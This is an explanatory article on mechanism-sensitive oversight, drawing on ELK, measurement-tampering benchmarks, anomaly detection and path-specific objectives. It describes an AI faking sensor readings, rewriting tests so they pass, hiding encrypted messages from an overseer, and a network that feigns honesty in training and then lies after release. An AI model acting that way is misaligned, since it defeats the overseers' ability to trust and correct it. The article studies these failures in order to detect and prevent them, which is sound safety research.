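# Mechanism-sensitive oversight: checking how an AI system brings about the results it selects

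## When a good result comes about in the wrong way

In mechanism-sensitive oversight, the people supervising an AI system check how it brings about a result as well as whether the result looks good. This matters for systems that choose actions by their predicted results, because such a system can either achieve what its designers wanted or make it look as if it had by interfering with the instruments that report the outcome. AI safety researchers have worked on this problem since the early 2010s, and their proposals draw on the theory of causation, research on the internal workings of neural networks, and experiments with language models.

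The overseer is the person, team or program that judges a system's actions and decides whether to accept or reward them. The route is the chain of causes from an action to a result, and a mechanism is the kind of process that links one stage of a route to the next.

The standard example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI alignment. A diamond sits in a vault full of sensors and moving equipment that, used in the right combination, could stop even a very sophisticated robbery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to work the equipment, so an AI system does it. The system's core is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. People rate some of these forecast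 videos, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings. A planner then searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose forecast gets the best rating.

The planner picks the sequence of actions *a* that maximizes *V*(*P*(*o*, *a*)), where *o* is the video so far, *P* is the predictor and *V* is the learned rating. The diamond itself is not in that expression. A better lock gives a high value because the diamond stays put and the camera shows it, but a photograph taped in front of the lens or a glass replica on the pedestal also gives a high value.

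A guard in an ordinary museum can trust the monitor because chance events hardly ever remove a diamond and leave its picture intact. A planner, however, selects actions by whether they are forecast to keep the diamond on screen. Suppose that a new lock does this in 97 of 100 forecast futures and a looped recording does it in all 100. The planner selects the recording because it scores higher on its only criterion, and no intent to deceive is needed. A more thorough search is more likely to find such an action if one exists, and many of the plans the planner considers are too complicated for the owner to follow step by step.

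Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, gave this failure its usual name. In measurement tampering, a system makes several measurements of an outcome all indicate success when the outcome has not occurred. They treat it as one kind of specification gaming, which means scoring well on an imperfect target, as when a game-playing program finds a glitch that yields points. Their everyday example is a coding model that is rewarded in training for passing tests and may alter the tests so that they pass, leaving the program broken.

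They also rebuilt the vault as short Python programs. The vault is a list that holds a diamond object, and a "robber" and a "protector" each run a few lines of code. The program then measures the greatest shine of any object in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, while the protector has rewritten the vault's code so that it always returns the right shine and description. All three measurements come out positive even though the diamond is gone.

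### Why better sensors may only postpone the failure

Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to add many independent sensors, such as a second camera trained on the first, a scale under the pedestal, or a guard who looks in every hour. But they are unwilling to rely on these, because sufficiently sophisticated plans may defeat them all. In the worst case they consider, the system incapacitates the guard and writes the guard's report. They also think it is dangerous in itself if an owner has to keep installing cameras to protect a diamond from the owner's own security system.

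Taylor and colleagues (2016) had reached much the same view using the example of a system meant to put food in a room. Its training data come from a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button on seeing food. A fake sandwich of the right weight that looks real from both the camera's and the person's angles would satisfy all three. The data fit "put food in the room" and "fool every sensor" equally well, so training on them does not favour the first. Taylor and colleagues thought that increasingly elaborate sensors were unlikely to keep pace with highly capable systems.

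Hardening the sensors may also change how the system fails. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* warns that repeated improvements to the measurements can produce systems that work well for a long time and then fail abruptly and catastrophically. Each improvement blocks the kinds of tampering that the system can currently find, so honest work becomes its best option and its record looks excellent. But the planner still judges actions by the same standard. It avoids clumsy tampering because that makes the sensors disagree and is rated poorly, so an overseer might see no tampering until a system can defeat all of the sensors together.

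Even so, the Alignment Research Center makes a reasonable case for hardening sensors in the same post. Engineers can attack their own sensors to learn how they fail, and can use other AI systems to help. An overseer does not need to prove that tampering took place. It can check whether the recorded actions and observations leave room for tampering, and reject a plan on slight suspicion. Many of the most worrying plans involve setting up a separate agent to do the tampering, and close supervision might catch that step. It is also much easier to build sensors that withstand randomly generated actions than sensors that withstand a deliberate, capable attack.

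Two worries remain. The first is that a sensor reading may just be whatever ends up in a file in a data centre, in which case anyone who controls the data centre can rewrite every reading, however good the cameras are. The second is that safety would depend on the defenders keeping physical control against systems whose best-rated plans are plans to fool them. Hardening the sensors delays the problem, possibly for a long time, but the planner still rates faking the readings as highly as achieving the real result.

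### Informed oversight

The same difficulty arises even when there is no sensor to tamper with. In 2016 Paul Christiano, who later co-wrote the vault report, described an overseer who must judge whether a program's story is original. In Taylor and colleagues' account, the program has learnt from a large collection of human novels and may copy one of them, rewriting it just enough to defeat a text search. Anyone who compared the two books would see the copying at once, but the overseer has only the new one and does not know which novel to compare it with.

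Whether a text is original depends on where it came from, so an overseer cannot determine this by reading the text carefully. Being more intelligent than the program does not help the overseer much, because copying a novel takes far less work than detecting the copy.

Researchers call the general problem informed oversight. To reward an action correctly, the overseer must know what the agent knows about that action. *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016) states the problem formally. An agent A produces an output *y*, whose true worth to the overseer B is *U*(*y*). B cannot observe *U*(*y*) directly, so it rewards A with its own estimate, *B*(*y*). This works as intended if B's estimate is "efficient" relative to A, meaning that A cannot predict whether the estimate will be too high or too low. If A can tell that B overrates copied novels, A can get the highest reward by copying novels.

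Greater intelligence does not guarantee this condition, because A may have had a thought while producing *y* that B never had. Suppose B wants part of the solution to a Sudoku puzzle that has several solutions. A solves the whole grid but gives B only a few rows. B can find solutions of its own, but most of them disagree with A's rows, so B cannot tell whether those rows belong to any full solution.

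In a harder case, A hides a well-encrypted message for a third party in the lowest-order bits of a cat picture. Those bits normally look random, and so does the message. B cannot distinguish the picture from one with no hidden message unless it has the third party's private key, so it has to reward both equally.

Seeing how A arrived at its output would help the overseer. If the story-writing program looked up an old novel in a database while it worked, a log will show the lookup. If it memorised the novel during training, there is no lookup to log, and the overseer needs a way to read the program's internal workings. Taylor and colleagues discuss Christiano's suggestion that the program produce a report with each story, listing the works it drew on. Training would have to reward informative reports even when they expose plagiarism and lower the story's score. Nobody has settled what form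 a report must take to reveal an offence the overseer had not thought of.

In the vault example, the system itself should contain the missing information. Christiano and colleagues point out that the predictor could hardly forecast what a doctored camera will show unless its calculation somehow took the doctoring into account. Saying that the predictor "knows" about the doctoring means only this. They consider adding a "reporter", an extra component that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. People would train the reporter on scenes simple enough for them to be sure of the answer.

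But two different reporters would pass this training. An honest one translates what the predictor has inferred into human terms. The other reports what a person watching the video would believe. The two give identical answers on every scene that people understand and differ only where the video misleads the person, which is where the overseer needed help. Asking the system is therefore not a solution until there is some further reason to expect that training will produce the honest reporter.

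### The vault as a causal graph and as a network

A causal graph is a diagram of variables in which an arrow means that one directly affects another. A simple graph of the vault contains two routes from the action to the rating:

- action → diamond → image → rating
- action → camera → image → rating

The lock works by the first route, keeping the diamond where the camera can see it. The taped photograph works by the second. Someone who sees only the image and the rating cannot tell which route produced them.

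An intervention sets one variable from outside and lets everything downstream respond. It differs from observation because seeing a diamond in the image is evidence that one is in the room, but pasting one into the image provides no such evidence. If the owner takes the diamond out for a minute and the image does not change, the owner learns that the image no longer depends on the diamond.

Reward is the number a training procedure uses to measure success. After each attempt, the procedure adjusts the system so that actions like the highly rewarded ones become more likely. If the reward in the vault example is based on the camera image, training strengthens whatever actions produced that image, whether they used a lock or a photograph.

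A neural network is a very long calculation. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the network runs, and its activations are the intermediate values it computes for a particular input. In the vault example, the predictor's weights encode what it has learnt about cameras and robbers in general. Its activations on a given plan represent what it has computed about that plan, perhaps including the fact that someone will doctor the camera. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge") argues that, since the weights are all that training leaves behind, a model's weights and inputs should be enough to explain why it forecasts a diamond, without going back to how it was trained.

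A network that learns to act from reward alone may develop something that functions as a predictor without having a separate part that an engineer can disconnect. In that case, nobody sees a list of candidate plans with a forecast for each.

Chain of thought is the text in which a language model reasons before it answers or acts. A language model in charge of the vault might write that covering the lens is quicker than fixing the lock, and an overseer who read this in time could stop it. But the text is an output of the network, and it can leave out a consideration that led to the choice.

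### Where an overseer can act

An overseer can check only the measured result, one chosen step in the process that produced it, or the whole process, and can do so at different times.

The earliest stage is training, when the overseer decides what to reward and can refuse to reward a plan that gets a good result in the wrong way. Trustworthy examples are also easiest to collect during training. Roger and colleagues describe a system that first learns to imitate human demonstrations and then learns from reward. In the imitation phase, people understand what the system is doing and can rule out tampering, so they can collect a trusted set of examples in which the overseer is confident that the system behaved as intended. Once the system has learnt from reward, its plans may be too hard to understand for anyone to add to the set.

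While the system runs, the overseer can compare each new case with the normal ones and hold back any action that seems to arise in a different way. The Alignment Research Center suggests then shutting the system down and retraining it on that case. It concedes that this will not always work, because in some settings even a brief shutdown could be catastrophic, and in others nobody can say what the right behaviour would have been.

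The last opportunity is an investigation afterwards, using logs, saved transcripts and, if the overseer has kept it, the model itself. Such investigations are already needed: in 2026, the AI company Anthropic searched its records for more cases like four security tests in which its models had access to the open internet by mistake. By then the diamond may be gone, but investigators can spend days on a single decision and rerun it under altered conditions, which a check on a live system rarely has time for.

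## Checking the result, the mechanism or the full causal history

We can add a thief to the causal graph of the vault. Like the system's own action, the thief can affect the diamond, the camera or both. The expanded graph shows what an overseer might check.

An outcome check covers only the measured result, which here is the image or the rating people give it. A mechanism-sensitive check tests whether one chosen link in the causal chain works as intended. In the vault, the obvious choice is the link from diamond to image: light bounces off the diamond, passes through a lens that nobody has tampered with, and forms the picture. A history check covers everything that led to the image, including whatever kept the diamond on its pedestal.

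Mechanism-sensitive checks and history checks both need a standard of what is normal. The verdicts below assume a trusted set of a thousand nights on which no thief came, nobody touched the camera and the diamond stayed put.

| Case | Outcome check | Mechanism-sensitive check (diamond → image) | History check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody attempts a theft | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| A novel defence stops a thief | Accept | Accept | Reject |
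| Someone doctors the cameras | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| A thief leaves an atom-perfect replica | Accept | Accept, unless the check also covers how the diamond stays in place | Reject |
| The reading is right by luck | Accept | Reject | Reject |

The outcome check accepts every case because the image looks equally good in all of them.

The lucky reading occurs if the camera froze last week on a frame showing the diamond and the diamond happens to still be there. Geert Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, mentions a parallel from the philosophy of perception that David Lewis called veridical hallucination, in which the scene in front of a person happens to cause a hallucination of that same scene. The experience is accurate, but the person does not see what is there. Rejecting the frozen camera's reading is a false alarm about the diamond, but it is correct to reject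 the camera as evidence because it would show the same frame after a theft.

The replica is harder to catch because the camera still works as it always has, by picking up light from the object in front of it, so a check confined to that link finds nothing wrong. The Alignment Research Center nevertheless counts the replica as abnormal, because it wants to explain why the image stays the same from one frame to the next. Normally the image stays the same because the diamond's atoms hold their arrangement against small disturbances. In the theft, somebody engineered an enormous disturbance to end in the same arrangement. To catch this, the overseer has to check a further link, from the diamond a moment ago to the diamond now.

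Each link that an overseer adds to the check, including this one, can catch more trickery but can also be broken by honest work. A defence that stops the thief at the door still passes, because nobody disturbed the diamond. But if a guard wrestles the diamond back from the thief and returns it to the pedestal, the wider check will probably flag the rescue as well.

### The novel-defence problem

In the Alignment Research Center's analysis, the diamond can appear safe because nobody tries to steal it, because a clever defence stops someone who does, or because someone has tampered with the sensors. A method that compares new cases with those where nobody tries to steal the diamond can probably distinguish tampering from a clever defence. But it may also distinguish a clever defence from the cases without a theft attempt, and then it flags the defence and the tampering as equally suspicious.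 A planner that has to pass such a check cannot respond the first time someone tries to steal the diamond.

Mark Xu, a researcher at the center, discussed this in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP. Suppose a system has always protected the diamond by building walls. Then the devil turns up, and the only way to keep the diamond is to beat him at chess. Xu agreed that this is probably a different mechanism from building a wall, but he did not think the owner should care. The owner wants the diamond to appear on camera for the normal reason, but doesn't mind why it is there.

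In the discussion under the Alignment Research Center's post, a commenter called Vaniver raised the case of a system that designs a new drug for a cancer nobody has been able to cure. Nobody can say that the drug cures the cancer "for the normal reason", since there are no earlier cures to compare it with. Christiano replied that the patient should appear on camera for the normal reason but need not remain healthy for the normal reason. A mechanism-sensitive check covers the link from the patient's health to the picture of a healthy patient, which has plenty of trusted examples, but not the new link from the drug to the patient's health.

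This works when the goal is familiar and only the means are new. Vaniver doubted that it would extend to designs for a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical shell of solar collectors around a star. That doubt seems justified, at least for a check on the whole sphere, because there are no trusted readings from a working one.

It also helps to separate a novel defence from a faulty reading when looking for the cause of an anomaly. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) treats sensor malfunctions and changes in the underlying process as different interventions on one causal graph, and argues that earlier methods had blurred them. In the vault, a doctored camera is a measurement anomaly and a new defence is a change of mechanism upstream of the camera. Both make the night unusual, but only the doctored camera makes the picture untrustworthy. (The terms can confuse here.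 In that paper a mechanistic anomaly is a change in the process that generates the data, whereas mechanistic anomaly detection looks for a change in how a model produces its output.)

Filan asked what would happen if a helpful system changed the chosen link itself by improving the sensors, for instance by making the human observers more alert. Xu was unsure, but suggested that people could upgrade the sensors themselves, a little at a time. If they add a sixth camera to a set of five, the old definition of "the diamond is there" still refers only to the first five. They can use those five to confirm that the diamond is present, collect a new trusted set that includes the sixth, and start again from there. This would not work if somebody replaced all the cameras at once, because no familiar sensor would be left to check the new ones against.

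Xu also considered limiting the check to part of the system. Suppose one component proposes an action, another predicts its consequences, and a third looks for a diamond in the predicted image. If the check covers only the prediction and the image, it should not raise an alarm just because the plan is original. Filan objected that somebody must either build the network in those pieces or find them inside a network trained as a whole. Xu did not find this version especially plausible either, and moved on to another way of locating the link.

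A check that flags every novelty could still be useful where people have time to examine each unfamiliar case as it comes up.

### Locating the link with two sensors

So far the overseer has been told to check the link from diamond to image, but an automated method would get the graph without labels. With a single camera, "the normal reason for this reading" might mean a diamond in the room, a pattern of light at the lens or a signal in the cable. All three lie on the same path, and the Alignment Research Center thinks a single sensor is not enough to pick out any one of them.

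It proposes using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond, and tracing their causes backwards until they first meet. On quiet nights and after a successful defence, they meet at the diamond, which appears in the picture and presses on the plate. If someone doctors the camera and separately puts a weight on the plate, the diamond is no longer the common cause of the two readings.

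Xu gave Filan some figures to show how this might appear in data. Suppose a diamond is present in half of the trusted examples and both sensors report correctly. Each sensor then gives a positive reading half the time. If they were independent, both would be positive 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time, but in fact both are positive 50% of the time. The difference is the covariance of the two readings, a measure of how far they vary together:

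Cov(camera, plate) = 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25

This equals the variance of the diamond's presence, 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, so the diamond's presence or absence accounts for all of the agreement between the sensors.

Real sensors also make occasional errors. Suppose both wrongly report a diamond at the same time on one night in a thousand. An explanation of the trusted set can omit this coincidence and still cover all but about one part in a thousand of what it is meant to explain. On a night when the system has manipulated both sensors, an explanation without the coincidence can still account for the camera's reading and the plate's reading separately, but not for their agreement. If an omission barely weakens the explanation on the trusted set but greatly weakens it on a new case, the new case probably works differently.

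The method treats a novel defence differently because the explanation must account for each sensor's reading separately. The camera shows a diamond only because the defence kept it there, so the explanation must include the defence. It must also include the link from the diamond to the sensors' agreement, because without that link the explanation would fail on the trusted set. Together, the defence and the link explain why both sensors are positive, so the defence passes.

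In this kind of explanation, the camera is positive and the plate is positive, but it does not follow that both are. Xu admitted that this sounds absurd. It depends on recording how often things happen together separately from how often each happens. The center was still working on how to write down such explanations and measure what they account for.

Xu illustrates the intended effect with five levers that each cost a dollar to pull. Pulling the first three builds a wall that stops the robber. The fourth and fifth each switch on one of the two sensors. A planner that minimizes the cost of getting two positive readings pulls the fourth and fifth levers, for two dollars. The two-sensor check rejects that plan and accepts the three-dollar wall.

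Filan reasonably objected that if a capable system wants both sensors to report a diamond, that desire is itself a common cause of the two readings. Xu replied that an explanation has to be more detailed, because wanting a positive reading does not by itself produce one. The system still has to manipulate the camera in one way and the plate in another. Xu was not certain that this solved the problem, and called the area confusing.

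An overseer who wants to pick out the diamond also needs sensors that have as little as possible in common apart from the diamond. If the camera and the plate send their signals to one recorder, tracing back from the stored readings reaches the recorder before the diamond. A system that rewrote the recorder's files would then produce both readings through a single cause.

The Alignment Research Center described the two-sensor approach as plausible for simple kinds of explanation, but had mostly set it aside until it had a better account of explanation in general. In the comments, Christiano said that he was more confident in the research direction than in this strategy. Still, the proposal describes tampering without requiring a list of possible tricks. It rests on an idea from the center's post on distinguishing mechanisms, that untampered readings agree because the world they measure is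 consistent, while tampered readings agree because somebody designed them to.

### Training as part of the history

The history of an AI system's output also includes the training that produced the system, and explanations of the output differ in whether they refer to that training. The Alignment Research Center calls an explanation teleological if it says that the predictor forecasts a stable diamond because people trained it to match reality, where diamonds stay where they are. A mechanistic explanation leaves out the training and shows how these weights, applied to these inputs, produce this pattern of pixels.

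Two predictors can have the same teleological explanation, that people trained them to match the same reality, but work by different mechanisms. A simple predictor might treat objects as basic things whose properties persist. A more complex one might contain a detailed model of physics, in which the picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms.

Since the weights *w* and the input *x* are enough to explain the output *y*, they "screen off" the training history *h*, which adds no further information:

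P(*y* | *w*, *x*, *h*) = P(*y* | *w*, *x*)

Two networks could have identical weights even though one came from a careful laboratory and the other from an attacker trying to plant a hidden flaw. They would perform the same calculation on every input, so if an overseer compared them with the same trusted set, both would pass a mechanism-sensitive check or both would fail. A history check could accept one and reject the other.

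*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) sets up its detection problem on this basis. The defender receives a network's weights and a set of trusted examples, but knows nothing about the training process or data, and must judge whether a new output comes from the same mechanisms that produce the network's outputs on the trusted examples.

A network's causal history is still useful as evidence. The weights of a large network are hard to read, so an overseer who learns that an attacker supplied the training data has good reason to examine the network more closely. Once the overseer discovers that the laboratory's network is identical to the attacker's, they should be equally suspicious of both.

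Choosing trusted examples also requires knowing something about their history, because somebody has to know that they involved no tampering. Xu suggested to Filan that one could start from a network with random weights. Such a network cannot carry out a coherent plan to fool every sensor, so if a diamond appears on camera while it is acting, the diamond is there. One could then ask whether diamonds appear on camera for the same reason when a trained system is acting. Xu did not claim to have worked this idea out.

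Leaving out the teleological explanation may lose something important. In the comments on the Alignment Research Center's post, Ramana Kumar argued that a mechanistic explanation describes circuits and may be only weakly connected to actual diamonds. On every trusted example, a group of circuits might behave like a belief that objects persist, but then fail on an unfamiliar input. They would still produce the same forecast, for what looked like the normal reason, even though the diamond was gone.

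Christiano was willing to assume that a system's concepts could be arbitrarily strange, but he asked for a concrete story that begins with what happens in the world to make the missing diamond look undisturbed. He could not construct one, and he tentatively thought that such a case could not happen. He added that finding any one explanation that covers the trusted set and fails on the new case is enough for the check. Kumar's worry is hard to assess without a more exact notion of explanation, as Christiano acknowledged.

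### Wanted results and wayward causes

Philosophers ran into a similar problem when they tried to define intentional action. On a causal theory, someone acts intentionally when suitable beliefs and desires cause what they do. In *Freedom to Act*, Donald Davidson (1973) described a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that he loosens his hold. His belief and desire caused the movement they would have justified, but he never chose to let go.

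Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. In another of Davidson's examples, which he took from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death. Here the deviation occurs outside the agent, after he has acted, whereas the climber's nerves are a deviation inside him, between his reasons and the movement of his hand. An AI system could go wrong in either place, so checking the cameras does not replace testing the system's reasons.

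Davidson thought that the causes must follow "the right sort of route", but he despaired of saying in general what that route is. Keil defends Davidson's pessimism, arguing that nothing in nature separates normal from deviant causes, just as nothing in nature separates the effects of a medicine from its side effects, which are the effects that nobody wanted. One cannot define deviance as a departure from the agent's plan either, because every course of events departs from the plan a little.

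An overseer's task is easier than Davidson's because it doesn't need a definition that covers every action. It can choose a link for a particular purpose and point to examples of that link working. Suppose the vault's new lock jams, and the grinding noise frightens the thief away. An owner who only wants to know whether the diamond is still there can accept this, but anyone judging the system's skill as a locksmith should treat it like the wild pigs case. Keil's point still applies, since the overseer's purpose and choice of examples determine which routes count as normal.

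Asking whether the image would have changed if the diamond had vanished is not quite enough to tell whether the link works. Suppose the system has installed a standby projector that comes on only if the diamond disappears. While the diamond is there, its light forms the image in the ordinary way, but removing it would change nothing on the screen. Davidson considers a human version of this case, which he credits to Harry Frankfurt, and concludes that a person who does something by choice still acts intentionally, even if other forces would have made him do it anyway. In the same way, the diamond still produces the image, although any sensible owner would want to know about the projector.

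### How finely to count mechanisms

Even after choosing a link, the overseer has to decide how much that link can vary and still count as the same mechanism. Epistemologists call this the generality problem. It arises for reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if the process that produced it reliably leads to true beliefs.

Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, describe Smith, who looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and believes that there is a maple nearby. The sequence of events in her eyes and brain that produced this belief happened only once, but reliability is a tendency, so only a repeatable type of process can be reliable. Smith's process belongs to an unlimited number of types. Forming beliefs by sight is fairly reliable, recognising maples by their leaves is more reliable, and identifying a tree behind a solid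 obstruction is generally unreliable, although here the obstruction is a pane of glass. Reliabilism cannot be used to judge whether her belief is justified until somebody specifies which type counts.

The cause of the image in the vault can also be described more or less narrowly. One description is "light from a diamond reaches the lens." A narrower one, "light from a diamond under the old bulb reaches the lens," would make the check fail as soon as someone changed the bulb. A broader one, "something makes the image look right," would include the photograph taped over the camera.

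Conee and Feldman require a solution to be principled, to give defensible verdicts and to stay true to the theory it is meant to rescue. They compare a theory that picks types case by case to the claim that horses win races by being "the suitable type" of horse, when the only way to identify that type is to see which horse won. They also reject a version of reliabilism with just two types of process, belief based on adequate evidence and belief based on inadequate evidence, because it assumes the judgement the theory was supposed to deliver. An overseer who sorted routes into "honest" and "dishonest" would make the same mistake. After examining several proposals, they judge the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak".

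Jack Lyons is more hopeful in *Algorithm and Parameters*. He classifies mental processes by their algorithm, the step-by-step procedure that turns inputs into outputs, and by the values of the psychological variables that affect it, such as attention or the contrast of the image on the retina. Looking up a product in a table, adding repeatedly and using the digit-by-digit method taught in schools are different algorithms for multiplication, even though they give the same answers. Classifying by algorithm also avoids dividing processes too finely. Psychologists have evidence that people recognise faces by a different process from other objects, but nobody thinks there is one process for recognising ukuleles and another for candles.

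Lyons also separates how finely to classify a process from how far back in time it extends. Questions about how far back it extends include whether remembering something includes the moment one first learned it, and whether a way of thinking must have been acquired by a reliable method to count as reliable now. These are similar to the question of whether to include an AI system's training in the check, and answering them does not settle how finely to divide the process running today.

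Xu's informal account of mechanisms resembles classification by algorithm. He told Filan that if a network has learned to add and it adds larger numbers than it has ever seen in the same way, nothing anomalous has happened. Similarly, an AI journalist that reports an unprecedented coup by describing what its cameras show is doing what it always did, but if it starts inventing the news, its mechanism has changed. Filan replied that people who learn chess for the first time begin to think about tempo and position, so their reasoning stays the same only at a very high level. At a sufficiently high level, a system that is always waiting for a chance to seize power is also doing the same thing every day. Xu called this an extremely valid objection.

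### A deceptive model that acts "for the same reason"

The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a video-predicting network whose real goal is to produce as many paperclips as possible. During training it makes accurate predictions because it has concluded that it must do so to survive. After its release it makes deliberately false ones to help a robot rebellion. At a coarse level, the same mechanism explains both, since the network makes whichever predictions will lead to the most paperclips. A check that describes mechanisms this coarsely would classify the false predictions as normal behaviour.

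Christiano responds by asking what makes the outputs vary. In training, the network's predictions differ from one video to the next because its beliefs about the videos differ, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. After the betrayal, its predictions differ because its strategic calculations differ. The same parts of the network may be active in both settings, but different mechanisms cause the variation.

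A simple formula makes the argument easier to follow. Let *b* be what the network believes, *s* the answer that would best serve its plans, and *d* its decision, with *d* = 1 for honesty and *d* = 0 for deceit. Its output is

*y* = *d* · *b* + (1 − *d*) · *s*

On the trusted set, *d* is always 1, so *y* = *b* and all of the variation in *y* comes from *b*. An explanation that treats *d* as a constant loses no accuracy there. On the day of the betrayal, *d* = 0 and the output is *s*. The explanation still holds *d* at 1, so it predicts an output that the diamond is about to vanish. The actual output is that the diamond will stay, so it counts as potentially abnormal.

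Vikrant Varma suggested in a comment on the Alignment Research Center's post that deceptive reasoning might already be among the causes of the network's good behaviour, perhaps because the network had learned about anomaly detection. Any explanation of the trusted set would then include that reasoning. Christiano answered that the network can consider the question "Should I tell the truth?" on every trusted example without undermining the method. As long as the answer is always yes, some explanation can replace the deliberation with a fixed yes and still account for everything in the trusted set, but that explanation fails when the answer changes.

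This gives a rule for counting mechanisms that does not mention honesty. Behaviour is new if it depends on something that an explanation can leave out while still accounting for the trusted set. The rule meets Conee and Feldman's demand for a principle without assuming the verdict. It is less clear whether its verdicts are defensible. Xu applied the same reasoning to a system that checks the date every day and plans to attack on day 50, when training covered only the first 40 days. "It is not yet day 50" was always true in training, so the attack depends on something new. But "it is not yet 2024" may also have been always true in training, in which case a detector that follows the rule will raise a false alarm on New Year's Day.

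For a slowly changing world, Xu proposed letting people inspect each alarm and add the harmless cases to the list of approved mechanisms. He estimated that if new cases come from the same distribution as a million trusted ones, false alarms should occur roughly once in a million cases, because anything more common would already have turned up. The reasoning also depends on the trusted set being clean, which Xu said he wanted to assume. If the network told a few small, undetected lies during training, then *d* already varied in the trusted set. An explanation might then have to include the decision to deceive, and a later, much larger lie could pass as normal.

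## Training that rewards only the permitted route

An overseer who has chosen a link to protect can use that choice to shape the training reward as well as to accept or reject finished plans. The plan then earns nothing for any part of its success that came by the wrong route. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a general way to do this.

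Their main example is a system that recommends articles and earns a reward for every click. It can get clicks by finding articles that its users already like or by nudging users towards tastes that are easier to predict. The reward is the same either way. To write a better reward, somebody would have to decide which tastes people ought to have. Farquhar and colleagues avoid that decision by removing the reward for changing tastes in any direction.

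### Scoring an action with some variables held fixed

The overseer first marks some variables as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to say what values they should have and that deliberately influencing them can easily do harm. For example, people's political views have no agreed ranking, and it may be wrong to write one into a program. Deliberately moving an asset's price may count as market manipulation. The program that computes the reward is also delicate, because a rule against altering it is worthless once the altered version computes the reward.

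Next, the overseer picks a default action and works out what values the delicate variables would have if the system took it. The overseer then scores each candidate action as if the delicate variables had those values and everything else responded to that action as usual.

Suppose recommendation H earns 6 clicks and doesn't change the user's tastes. Recommendation M earns 5 clicks from the user's existing tastes, plus 4 more by changing those tastes.

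| Recommendation | Clicks with tastes at default | Extra clicks from shifted tastes | Ordinary reward | Path-specific reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| M | 5 | 4 | 9 | 5 |

Ordinary training favors M, which gets 9 clicks to H's 6. With the user's tastes held at their default, H wins 6 to 5. M loses because it gets no credit for the 4 clicks that came through changed tastes, but it isn't penalized for manipulating the user. If M earned 7 clicks from existing tastes, it would win and still change the user's tastes.

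To write this as a formula, let *a* be the candidate action, *ā* the default action and *Z*(*a*) the values that the delicate variables take after *a*. Ordinary training maximizes the total reward *U*(*a*, *Z*(*a*)). The path-specific objective is

*U*(*a*, *Z*(*ā*))

When rewards arrive over many steps, *U* also depends on chance and on the system's later actions. The calculation takes those actions from the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that the system currently expects to follow.

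Strictly, a path-specific effect is the difference *U*(*a*, *Z*(*ā*)) − *U*(*ā*, *Z*(*ā*)), which compares the candidate with the default when the change passes only along the permitted arrows. The second term is the same for every candidate, so omitting it does not change the ranking. For example, if the default recommendation earns 3 clicks, the effect of H is 3 and the effect of M is 2.

In the vault, an overseer could mark the camera as delicate and score each plan by what the camera would show if nobody touched it. In the earlier example, the lock scored 97 over 100 forecast futures and the looped recording scored 100. Suppose that thieves would take an unprotected diamond in 40 of those futures. An untouched camera would then show an empty pedestal 40 times, so the recording's score would drop to 60, while the lock would still score 97. The overseer does not need to approve the whole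 history of the result, as a history check would require, or to recognise the recording as a trick.

### When an agent gains by controlling a variable

Farquhar and colleagues test for such situations using a criterion that Everitt and others published in 2021. Roughly, an agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if it can get more reward by controlling that variable.

The exact definition compares two situations. In one, the agent takes its best action, *b*, and everything responds normally. In the other, it still takes *b*, but the variable *X* behaves as though it had taken some other action *a*. There is an incentive over *X* if, given what the agent knows when it acts, the expected rewards differ for some *a*:

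E[*U*(*b*, *X*(*a*))] ≠ E[*U*(*b*, *X*(*b*))]

Under ordinary reward, the recommender's best action is M, which is worth 9. M would be worth 5 if it affected tastes the way H does, and this difference gives the recommender an incentive to control tastes. Under the path-specific objective, the best action is H, which is worth 6 whatever happens to tastes, so the recommender no longer has that incentive.

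A causal graph can often show, without any numbers, whether an agent has an incentive over *X*, because such an incentive is possible only if a chain of arrows leads from the action to *X* and on to the reward. The path-specific objective trains the agent as if its actions had no direct or indirect effect on the delicate variables. An agent optimal for this objective does not use those variables as a means, and on one formal definition of intention it does not intend to change them. It may still change them as a side effect.

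In a series of posts on the causal foundations of safe AI, Ward, Everitt and colleagues contrast this with an impact measure, which penalises the system for moving users' tastes away from what they would otherwise have been. The penalty may be too small to change the system's choice. If M loses 2 points for shifting tastes, it still wins by 7 to 6. A penalised system also gains by keeping tastes at their predicted values, so it might discourage a user from taking up a new interest. A path-specific recommender has no incentive to encourage or discourage that interest.

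Ward and colleagues apply the same graph test to two other remedies: an AI helper that points out mistakes and manipulation to the overseer, and tools for reading the system's internal workings. Both should make the overseer's ratings more accurate. But the ratings still depend on what the overseer believes, and the system's behaviour still affects those beliefs. The system therefore still has an incentive to mislead the overseer, and it gains an incentive to mislead the helper or the tools.

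### Two experiments

Farquhar and colleagues first tried their objective on a small puzzle in which an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way is worth 1 point and the short way is worth 10. A person is blocking the short way, but the agent can push them into a river. An agent with ordinary training pushes the person and collects 10 points. The researchers then marked the person's position as delicate and scored actions as if it would stay as it was. Under this scoring, pushing the person no longer opened the short way, so the agent took the long way.

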